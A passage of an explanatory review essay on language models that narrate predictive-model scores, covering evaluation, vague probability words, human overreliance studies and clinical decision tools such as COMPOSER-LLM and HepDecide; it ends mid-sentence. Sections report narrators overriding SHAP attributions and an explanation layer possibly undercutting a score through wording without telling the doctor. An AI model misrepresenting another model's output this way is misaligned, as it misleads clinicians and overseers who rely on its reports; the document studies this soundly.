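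The measured gains also depend on the evaluator, which guided the rewriting and also graded the results. He and Martens checked the narratives it flagged as faulty and found that some were arguably fine. They did not check the much larger number it passed, relying instead on an earlier validation in which a similar evaluator missed no errors.

Even a perfect evaluator would miss a lot under these rules. A feature's value counts as correct if the narrative gives no figure for it, so "a high lactate" scores as well as "a lactate of 4.2". The check also doesn't cover interpretations the narrator adds. One football narrative that passed described a team's fouls as "likely reflecting poor discipline", which no SHAP value could show. The researchers tried to assess plausibility with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, but the results were not useful.

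### Accurate sentences, different decisions

Suppose the invented patient's doctor starts antibiotics whenever the risk of death is above 20%. If the doctor sees the patient's score of 24%, she will start them. If she reads only that the risk is "elevated", she has to guess whether it is above 20%, because the word could equally describe a risk of 12% or 60%. "She will probably survive" would be accurate at any risk below 50%. Both wordings are true of this patient, but the first might lead the doctor to treat her and the second to wait.

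The language model can also change a reader's impression by choosing which factors to mention. A narrative that mentions only what raised the score would leave out the patient's normal blood pressure, and one that mentions only the blood pressure would give the opposite impression. A fixed rule, such as always reporting the three largest attributions, would at least take that choice away from the language model.

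The order of the facts also affects the reader's impression, but more subtly. "Her blood pressure is normal, but her lactate is twice the upper limit" ends on the danger, while "Her lactate is twice the upper limit, but her blood pressure is normal" gives the same facts and ends on the reassurance. The check by He and Martens would probably fail the first version, because it usually treats the order in which features appear as their order of importance. It would pass the second because lactate comes first, even though that version sounds more reassuring.

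*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the probabilities that 19 language models and people attach to eleven expressions, such as "possible". Each model gave each expression a number from 0 to 100 ten times, and the figures for people are averages from 20 studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people did.

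A gap of that size could change a decision. For example, a doctor might give a treatment only when the risk of a complication is above 40%. If a language model described a 51% risk as "possible" and she took that to mean 37%, she would withhold a treatment that the score supports.

Petridis and colleagues also tested the direction an explanation layer needs, from number to word. They gave each model 30 random numbers, asked for a word or short phrase for each, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase represents. They did this five times for each number. Most models were fairly consistent, but a few did no better than chance. An explanation layer needs this consistency, but it doesn't guarantee that a human reader will recover the number.

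People don't agree on what words like "possible" mean either. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), they use "possible", and understand it, to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also take such words to mean higher probabilities when an event is common or its consequences are severe. "Possible death" may therefore suggest a higher probability than "possible nausea", even if the language model had the same probability for both.

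Hedging words can also express the language model's confidence in its own statements. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical readings of 115 expressions and used them to interpret the hedges in language models' answers to test questions. The readings often gave some indication of whether an answer was correct, but they did worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of mathematics problems. A reader who sees "she may be developing sepsis" in a narrative cannot tell whether "may" reflects the predictive model's score or the language model's doubt about its own interpretation.

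### When the language model and the score disagree

A language model that receives parts of the record can reach a different conclusion from the predictive model. It might treat the hypothetical patient's high lactate and normal blood pressure as signs of early shock and put her risk well above 24%. It could state that disagreement, or restate the score and leave out its own estimate. It could also report the score accurately but in alarming words, which would partly override the predictive model without telling the doctor.

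He and Martens found that narrators sometimes override the attributions. In one case, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing. The narrator wrote that the lack of support had lowered the chance, which fits common sense but is false about the model. The change also hid a possible warning, since a teacher who read the original attribution might have asked whether something was wrong with the predictive model. Making the narrator copy the attribution keeps the explanation faithful to the model, but readers may then believe something false about students. It would be better to report the attribution and point out that it is surprising.

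Geng and colleagues propose a direct test of override. A researcher would give a language model a borrower's details and a deliberately shuffled ranking and see whether the model follows the ranking or substitutes its own. They have not run this test. Their translator prompt could not reveal an override because it contained no borrower details that could conflict with the ranking and prohibited any reordering.

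Whether a language model should override a score depends on how reliable the score is, how serious a mistake would be and how hard the score is to check. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models can weigh these things in 324 invented scenarios. In each scenario, a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or take over. The scenario states how the partner behaves and the cost of every action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each point.

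GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash down to 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B. Unnecessary checking was a common mistake. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test whose value was easy to calculate:

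net value of a check = expected loss it prevents − its price

0.046 − 0.30 = −0.254

In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the correct probability of each possible state of the partner, but this didn't reliably help. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a language model will make good recommendations just because it receives a well-calibrated score.

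The benchmark shows that language models can rely on a partner sensibly when they know the rules, and that the choice of model matters a lot. It can't show how often a model would wrongly overrule a clinical or credit score. A hospital may know how accurate its predictive model is on average, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient, and doctors may disagree about how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are worth one prevented death. The models in the benchmark also chose from a list of actions, so it doesn't measure the distrust an explanation layer can express through its wording.

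Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI with Orchestrator-Agent Trust*, had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-VL classify 160 photographs of apple leaves by disease. A third language model, o3-mini, then made the final decision using their answers, reasons and stated confidence, without seeing the photographs. In all three set-ups the researchers tried, the final decisions were less accurate than GPT-4o's own answers.

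| Set-up | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-VL | Final decision by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 56.9% | 45.0% | 48.1% |
| Both image models trained on leaf photographs | 98.1% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| No special training, but with reliability records and a second look | 87.5% | 73.1% | 85.6% |

In the last set-up, o3-mini disagreed with GPT-4o on 36 photographs and was right about 16 of them. The accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o was right about 19, so always accepting its answer would have produced three more correct decisions. Roumeliotis and colleagues nevertheless take o3-mini's result as support for having a model arbitrate. When o3-mini disagreed with the weaker Qwen, it was right 21 times out of 22. An explanation layer in a hospital might do better than o3-mini did against a strong predictive model, because it can read parts of the record, while o3-mini had only the other models'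 accounts of the photographs.

Asking a model to reconsider can introduce new errors. When o3-mini sent doubtful cases back with similar photographs for comparison, GPT-4o changed a correct answer to a wrong one 3 times and Qwen did so 22 times. Yet when the models kept their original answers, they were usually wrong. GPT-4o was right in 3 of 20 such cases and Qwen in 5 of 47.

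## Whether people follow the score or the narrative

Experiments on readers measure four things that can change separately. Reliance is how often a person's decision follows the system's output, whether the output is right or wrong. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct output and departs from incorrect output. Confidence is how sure the person feels, and accuracy is how often their decisions are right.

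Suppose a predictive model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. Without a narrative, readers follow 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With a narrative, they follow 86% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones.

accuracy without a narrative = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 74%

accuracy with a narrative = 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.46 = 74%

Overall reliance has risen from 68% to about 76%, but accuracy is the same because the extra errors readers accept cancel out the extra correct answers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking, would show up here as the rise from 40% to 54%.

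### More reliance, but no more accuracy

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether an adult earned more than a certain income, and four judged whether a school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group for each task saw only these, while the others also saw GPT-4o's explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

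Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats (p = 0.44). Reliance did (p = 0.03), but the only clear increase was from the bare prediction to the neutral text. Reliance fell back with the most extreme version, perhaps because the exaggerated language put readers off. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising as the text became more persuasive.

Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so another experiment needs to confirm the result. The share of participants who were more accurate than the AI was 30% among those who saw only the prediction, 31% among those who saw neutral text, and 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions. These differences could easily be due to chance.

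This experiment resembles the narrative swap test, except that every text supported the prediction. The results show the effect of a more forceful style, but not what happens when the text goes against the prediction.

### Three accounts of one field experiment

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people doing real screening work. Their 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals for a health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports ventures with a social purpose. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The experiment compared decisions made without AI, with only the recommendation, and with the recommendation and a written rationale.

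The recommendation itself had a large effect. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the experiment, evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, while evaluators who never saw its recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time. Agreement rates are usually reported without such a baseline, which here suggests that seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 21 percentage points.

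Whether the rationale helped is harder to establish, because the published account has changed:

| Version | Effect of the rationale on compliance | Effect on the quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 working paper | Evaluators followed GPT-4 12 points more often on subjective criteria, with no difference on objective ones | Not among the main findings |
| 2025 conference paper | More compliance, especially with rejections | Both AI conditions beat unaided screening, and the rationale added nothing |
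| 2026 version | More compliance, especially with rejections | Bare recommendations improved decisions, but explained ones did not |

The working paper's title, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, invites a favourable reading, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* gave it one, describing the narrative approach as "particularly effective". It based this on evaluators following the explained recommendations more often, which shows reliance, not accuracy. The account of the 2026 version comes from Wright (2026), who quotes it in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

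The 2025 and 2026 versions differ on whether recommendations with a rationale led to better decisions than no AI. In the 2026 version, adding the rationale removed the gain from a bare recommendation. Both versions report that the rationale increased compliance without improving decisions more than a bare recommendation did. Average agreement with the AI was about the same with and without the rationale, so the extra compliance was probably concentrated in recommendations to reject, where both versions report it.

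Evaluators who read a rationale rejected more proposals that a panel of four experts would have advanced. Wright reports that they also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and departs from it. But as Okoone points out, they advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected. That tradeoff is bad for a competition looking for unusual ideas, while a fraud team might accept it. These comparisons also rely on the experts' judgment, and four people can be wrong about which early ideas will succeed.

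### Working out the trade-off

Researchers need to know when the advice was wrong to separate an explanation's benefit from its harm. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used exam questions with one correct answer. They asked 257 medical students to choose a medication in 15 cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. Half of the students saw an explanation with the advice. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time.

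The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a student finally gave to the correct drug:

| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

Because GPT-4o was usually right, the explanations helped on average:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

The same figures give the accuracy at which the gains and losses would cancel out. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the break-even point is where p × 6.3 equals (1 − p) × 4.9:

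p = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 44%

The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reported a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 points, which would put the break-even point at 4.6 / 8.9, or about 52%. But those effects would produce an average gain of only about 1.9 points, and the draft reports 3.2. Its main table already contains the effects of 6.3 and −4.9, so 44% is the better estimate.

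Passing either threshold shows only that explained advice beats unexplained advice, and the advice may still not be worth having. The students scored 61.7% on a preliminary test without any help, so an AI that was right 44% of the time would be less accurate than they were. The calculation also assumes that the two effects would stay the same with a better or worse AI, which nobody has tested, and that all points of accuracy are equally valuable. Suppose a hospital weights a point lost on wrong advice three times as heavily as a point gained on correct advice, because the doctor was the last safeguard in those cases. The break-even point then rises to 14.7 / (6.3 + 14.7) = 70%, just below GPT-4o's accuracy.

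A more accurate AI would make explanations look better on average without making its remaining errors easier to catch. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the effects stayed the same, explanations would add about 5.7 points on average. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see an improvement, even though in the other 5% of cases readers would still give the correct drug a probability of 9.4% instead of 14.3%, a fall of about a third.

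### How much the text adds to the answer

The earlier draft by Khanna and colleagues also divides the cases by whether the student's first choice was correct. The figures below are the probabilities students gave to the correct drug at each point.

| | Before any advice | After bare advice | After explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right at first, AI wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |

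Students who had started with the right drug lost about 44 points when the AI gave a wrong recommendation without an explanation, and another 14 when it added one. When the AI corrected a student's mistake, the recommendation added about 66 points and the explanation added 14 more. In this experiment, students mostly followed the recommendation, and the explanation made them more likely to follow it.

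The explanations also harmed some of the students who least needed the advice. Those who were competent but unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points to explanations of wrong advice and gained only 3.6 from explanations of correct advice. Students who performed poorly but felt certain gained 9.9 points overall.

Half of the students saw a single recommended drug, and the others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced accuracy by 6.6 points in the version with probabilities and by 3.1 points in the version with one drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm from explanations worse. But in these same cases, students who saw probabilities were more accurate to begin with, and even with an explanation they chose the correct drug 11.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% without an explanation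 and 7.3% with one for students who saw a single drug. The probabilities may have helped only because the second drug was sometimes correct.

Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues compared prose and numbers more directly. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of a model's errors when they read its fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". A revision in August 2026 dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The revised abstract concludes that no single kind of support works for every task. The comparison is relevant to deployers of stacked pipelines, who can show the number, the narrative or both, but it is too uncertain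 to settle that choice.

Other medical studies also found that bad advice is hard to resist when it comes with an explanation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

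In an older experiment, covered in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models. Adding explanations of what the models had considered restored only about 2 points, leaving accuracy 9.1 points below the unaided level, even though the explanations contained evidence of the bias. For example, one model tended to say that overweight people had heart failure, and its explanation pointed to body fat.

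### Feeling sure

Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by how tightly the students concentrated their points, on a scale from 0.2 (spread evenly over five drugs) to 1 (all on one drug). Explanations raised confidence from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right, and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong, even though they made the students less accurate in those cases.

The researchers also calculated how reliable a student's change of mind implied that she thought the AI was. Suppose she gives a drug 30%, and an AI that is right 73% of the time then recommends it. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, Bayes' rule says that she should now give it:

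(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 / 4) = 82%

If she moves to 90% instead, she is acting as if the AI were right 84% of the time. When the advice was correct, this implied accuracy averaged 83.9% without an explanation and 88.2% with one. When the advice was wrong, the averages were 75.8% and 79.2%. Students therefore gave the AI too much credit even without an explanation, and adding one raised the implied accuracy by another three or four points.

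Part of this excess may be justified, because a student who recognises that a recommendation fits the case has good reason to trust it more than the AI's average record would suggest. But the students also trusted the AI more than its record justified when its recommendations were wrong, and this reason doesn't apply to those cases.

Advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They designed difficult questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong, and let people decline to answer. As Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, and nearly doubled confidence.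 It made no difference whether people had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

Accuracy fell in large part because the advice was deliberately wrong. The collapse in "I don't know" answers is more informative, because an explanation layer normally writes something about every case. Marcoccia and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the advice less and say "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without AI. The effect may be smaller for doctors, who have stronger reasons to be careful than participants in an online study. These experiments tested advice in general, so they don't show what an explanation adds.

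### When explanations help

Explanations can serve purposes other than improving decisions. An auditor or a developer may want to know how a predictive model works. The bank-loan stories that Martens and colleagues tested helped lay readers understand the model much more than SHAP plots did, on one of the three questions. Someone who understands a model can fix it or stop using it, and an experiment that only counts correct decisions case by case would miss that benefit.

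Expertise seems to protect some readers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance for identifying skin conditions. Lay people given a language model's explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Experienced primary-care doctors benefited whether it was right or wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) adds that explanations did not make the doctors significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did, but that the doctors' confidence matched their correctness better. This helps because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

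In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the easiest for it to mislead. The results from the Chinese medical students only partly fit this. Overconfident novices gained the most from explanations, but competent students who doubted themselves lost the most when the AI was wrong. Experienced doctors may be better protected than competent students because they have seen enough patients to recognise an explanation that doesn't fit.

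Explanations can also teach. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that people can get better at making decisions themselves when explanations address the mistake they are likely to make, instead of only justifying the AI's answer. This matters for junior doctors and new loan officers who will one day have to catch the system's errors.

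One plausible reason for the mixed results is the effort that checking takes. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a reading comprehension experiment in which participants could check the AI's work by doing the task themselves or by studying its explanation. The two were equally hard, so participants accepted the AI's answer. The researcher Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

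The MIT Solve experiment offers some support for this view. The rationale increased compliance on subjective criteria, where there is little to look up, but not on objective ones. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. Those evaluators may already have been suspicious, so we can't conclude that reading the rationale caused the overrides. The argument also assumes that people look at the explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that people acting as loan officers often chose not to.

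### When the explainer is a separate model

Most of these experiments don't test a stacked pipeline, because one language model both gave the answer and explained it.

| Experiment | What made the prediction | What wrote the text | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Evaluators |
| Marusich and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Online participants |
| Khanna and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Medical students |
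| *From Text to Trust* | A separate AI | A language model | People |
| Lukassen and colleagues | XGBoost | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 |

A separate explanation layer could make errors easier or harder to catch than a model that explains its own answer. A model that explains its own answer will usually argue for it, and if the answer is wrong, the explanation may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. A separate layer might flag that a lactate result is six hours old, or report an attribution so odd that the reader starts to doubt the score. It might also write an equally fluent defence of a score it can't check. The experiments with a single model can't show which of these happens more often. They also compare an answer with and without supporting text, so they can't show whether people follow the score or the narrative when the two conflict.

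*From Text to Trust* (2025) comes closest to testing the explanation layer separately on human readers. In a randomised experiment, a language model analysed how each feature of a case might have contributed to another AI's recommendation. Some participants saw the analysis one feature at a time and others saw it all at once. Neither format significantly improved their decisions. The system is meant for AIs that don't explain their own recommendations, so the language model was suggesting possible reasons, much like the "autonomous explainer" that did so badly at guessing a credit model's top features. A language model given the real attributions might help more.

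Martens and colleagues tested loan stories that drew on a separate model's attributions, but they compared the stories only with SHAP plots, so we can't tell from the results what a narrative adds to a bare score.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested a complete pipeline in *Quality Without Usefulness*. An XGBoost model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, SHAP supplied the attributions, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives explaining the predictions for 60 weeks. The same two language models then stood in for human readers, making 2,730 judgments across five experiments. In one task, they estimated how far off each prediction was. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time with the attributions and the XGBoost model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. Narratives did not significantly improve accuracy in any experiment, although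 60 weeks of data could have been too little to detect a modest benefit.

The researchers sometimes swapped in a narrative about a different week to test whether the content mattered. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because both increases were small and the rise with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

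In the test that gave the clearest result, the researchers corrupted the household's earlier data, making consumption look low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks, and ran the predictive model and SHAP again. The new narratives described the attributions faithfully, but the predictions no longer matched real consumption. The judges then had to say whether each prediction was reliable.

| | Without a narrative | With a narrative |
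|---|---|---|
| Sound predictions that judges called reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted predictions that judges called unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The narratives mainly made the judges more willing to call any prediction reliable. As a result, the judges were right about slightly more of the sound predictions but caught only half as many of the bad ones. The narratives, which language models wrote, could have included the fact that a household rarely uses so little electricity in winter, but they presented the strange figures as if they made sense.

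Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more easily reassured by fluent text, but they have not tested this. Someone who pays a heating bill might notice the winter figures at once, or she might be busy and read only the narrative.

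## Clinical decision support

In hospitals, builders often want the explanation layer to recommend care as well as explain the score. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system for intensive care. An XGBoost model estimates the probability that a patient will die in the unit, and SHAP supplies the attributions. GPT-4o then writes a report with five parts: an interpretation of the risk factors, recommended examinations, suggested management, a follow-up plan and a summary.

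The predictive model ranks patients fairly well, giving a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived about 83% of the time (an AUROC of 0.829). This result is evidence only for the mortality estimates. The examinations and treatments come from GPT-4o, which the researchers used without extra training on intensive care.

### Where the recommendation comes from

Yeh and colleagues tested how much the predictive model contributes to the reports by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect on quality. They gave GPT-4o three versions of the input for each of 120 admissions: the patient's measurements alone, the measurements with the predicted risk, and the measurements with both the predicted risk and the SHAP values. They tested each version with a simple prompt, a detailed prompt that broke the task into steps, and the detailed prompt spread over a five-turn conversation.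 Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded all 1,080 reports on 25 items worth up to four points each.

| Prompt | Measurements only | Plus predicted risk | Plus risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

With the strongest prompt, adding the risk and SHAP values raised the grade by 1.2 points out of 100, about the same as raising one of the 25 items by one grade. Switching from the simple prompt to the conversation added 20.2 points without any output from the predictive model. The choice of language model also mattered more than the risk and SHAP values. In a separate comparison on 360 admissions using the strongest prompt, average grades ranged from 78.0 for Llama 4 Maverick to 96.0 for GPT-5 mini.

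These results suggest that most of the advice comes from GPT-4o's general medical knowledge and its reading of the measurements, guided by the prompt. GPT-4o would have written a treatment plan of nearly the same graded quality without the mortality score, but a clinician who sees that score at the top of the report could easily assume that the plan below it is based on the validated model.

Two reports with the same grade can recommend different treatments. For example, one might advise dialysis today and the other another day of observation. The study compared the quality of the reports but didn't count how many recommendations changed. A researcher could count them by moving the narrative swap test one stage earlier. The test would keep the patient's measurements fixed, tell the language model that the predicted risk is 5% in one run and 60% in another, and compare the treatment plans.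 If few plans differed, the score would have little influence on the advice, even if the report displayed it prominently.

The SHAP values were more useful with the detailed prompt, where they added 4.5 points on top of the predicted risk. Yeh and colleagues attribute the small gain in the conversation to a ceiling effect, because GPT-4o's reports were already good. But GPT-5 mini scored 96.0, so the scale had room above 89.8 and the ceiling would have to be specific to GPT-4o. The researchers also say that attributions add little when a measurement is clearly extreme but might help more with borderline values.

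The grading has weaknesses too. Claude's grades agreed almost perfectly with those of six clinicians on an earlier set of 90 reports, but that set mixed all three prompts, whose grades differ by about 20 points. Most careful graders could tell such reports apart, so the agreement doesn't show that clinicians would notice a difference of one point. The grading may also favour long reports, which a busy clinician might not welcome. GPT-5 mini wrote about three times as much as GPT-4o, although o3-mini also wrote more than GPT-4o and got a lower grade. Nobody used these reports to treat a patient, and Yeh and colleagues describe the work as a feasibility study.

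### Tying the advice to guidelines

If the advice comes mainly from the language model, builders can try to control what it draws on. *HepDecide* (Tokatlı, 2026) describes a prototype for doctors who have to decide whether to refer a patient to a liver specialist. Separate predictive models cover different stages of liver disease. The software uses SHAP to identify the five blood results or other features that contributed most, and marks each as above, within or below the normal range. It then searches a library of guidelines and reference documents for relevant passages. The language model receives the scores, the attributions, the patient's results and the two best-matching passages, and writes a narrative that a doctor can in principle trace to a source.

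This design makes some errors easier to catch. A doctor can open the cited guideline and check whether it recommends referral for a patient like hers, which she can't do with advice from a model's general knowledge. But each passage is only 800 characters long, so the language model sees about 250 words of guidance. If an exception for pregnant patients appears on the next page, it may be left out of the prompt. The hospital also has to update the library whenever the guidelines change. Otherwise, as Tokatlı warns, the system will confidently keep citing outdated advice.

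Guidelines can't correct a misunderstood score either. HepDecide labels one of its scores as liver-cancer severity, but the score comes from a model trained on people who already had liver cancer to predict whether they would survive for a year. The prototype displayed 16.9% for a 52-year-old man with obesity and otherwise normal results. Tokatlı cautions that this isn't the man's probability of having cancer, but a language model that receives the number and the label could easily write that it is. Citing an accurate passage about liver cancer might make the mistake more convincing.

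The evidence for HepDecide is thin, and Tokatlı is unusually open about that. On 121 test patients, the cirrhosis model had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for FIB-4, a simple formula based on age and three blood results. Only five of these patients had cirrhosis, too few to show which is better. Three liver specialists rated the generated reports during development, but the records no longer exist and Tokatlı withdrew the results. No clinician has used the system in a real consultation. Tokatlı nevertheless argues that hospitals should examine how such a system retrieves its sources as closely as they examine its predictive accuracy, because the narrative is what the clinician reads.

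### Systems in hospital use

Radiology has some of the clearest examples of one AI system writing up another's findings in daily use. HOPPR's Presto takes findings from AI models that a radiology practice has chosen and turns them into a draft report in the radiologist's own template, according to AuntMinnie's *HOPPR launches Presto AI reporting agent for radiology*. In a company announcement carried by Imaging Technology News (2026), one radiologist described using Presto in daily practice for a few months, and another said it saved him from dictating measurements. These vendor testimonials show that radiologists use Presto, but not that its reports are accurate. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot has a similar optional feature that presents a draft report or a set of findings from third-party AI models, according to Microsoft's *AI draft in Dragon Copilot (radiologists)*.

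Radiologists are well placed to check such drafts because they have the images in front of them. The doctor who ordered the scan may read only the finished report, and would then have much less chance of catching an error the radiologist missed.

The most widely used language models in hospitals mostly summarise records. Epic, which has 43.7% of the American market for acute-care hospital records software, has an assistant called Art that writes patient summaries at more than 300 organisations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). In March 2027, Epic plans to add Curiosity, a model that predicts outcomes such as readmission and stroke, to its records software. An executive described the two as parts of "a single integrated system". A natural next step would be for Art to present Curiosity's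 predictions, though Fierce Healthcare reports no such feature.

One of the better evaluations with practising clinicians concerns a system in which the language model filters scores instead of narrating them. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe COMPOSER-LLM, which warns emergency staff at the University of California San Diego about sepsis:

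1. A predictive model, COMPOSER, gives each patient a risk score from the structured record.
2. A score of 0.75 or more triggers an alert whatever the language model finds.
3. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it.
4. Separate calculators use those signs to rank the possible diagnoses.
5. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

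*COMPOSER-LLM*, an article about the project, reports that the researchers first ran the system in "silent mode". Adding the language model left the share of sepsis cases caught unchanged at 70.8% but raised the share of alerts that were correct from 25.1% to 58.2%. At the reported rates, a 20-bed unit would have about 4 false alarms a day instead of 16. The predictive model was essential to this result, since the language model caught only 34.4% of cases in an earlier test when it worked from the notes alone.

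Clinicians began receiving the filtered alerts in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares 2,539 alerts from before the change with 1,978 from after it at two emergency departments. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of the earlier alerts and 18–22% of the later ones. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

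The abstract's title treats the lower rejection rate as greater acceptance. The simpler explanation, which the silent test supports, is that the alerts were more often right. This is a good result for the filter, but it is little evidence of how well clinicians judge the alerts. The filter also gives the language model authority over borderline patients, because nurses can review only the alerts it lets through.

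Hospitals can also act on a score before anyone reads an explanation of it. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of an alert that automatically activates the hospital's rapid response team. The alerts were associated with fewer inpatient deaths. This doesn't prove that they saved lives, but it raises the possibility that, for urgent cases, getting a team to the bedside matters more than explaining the score better.

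Many other evaluations only ask clinicians what they think. Khalid and colleagues showed twelve cardiologists reports from their heart monitor. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists rated only a few representative heartbeats, and the researchers call the survey formative. Greater trust is useful only if it is warranted, and a survey like this can't test whether it is.

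### FDA's four criteria

In the United States, some software that helps clinicians make decisions is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a review before a company sells it. Congress exempted some software in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA published this guidance on 6 January and a corrected version on 29 January. It replaces a 2022 version, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance doesn't bind companies or the agency.

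To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four criteria:

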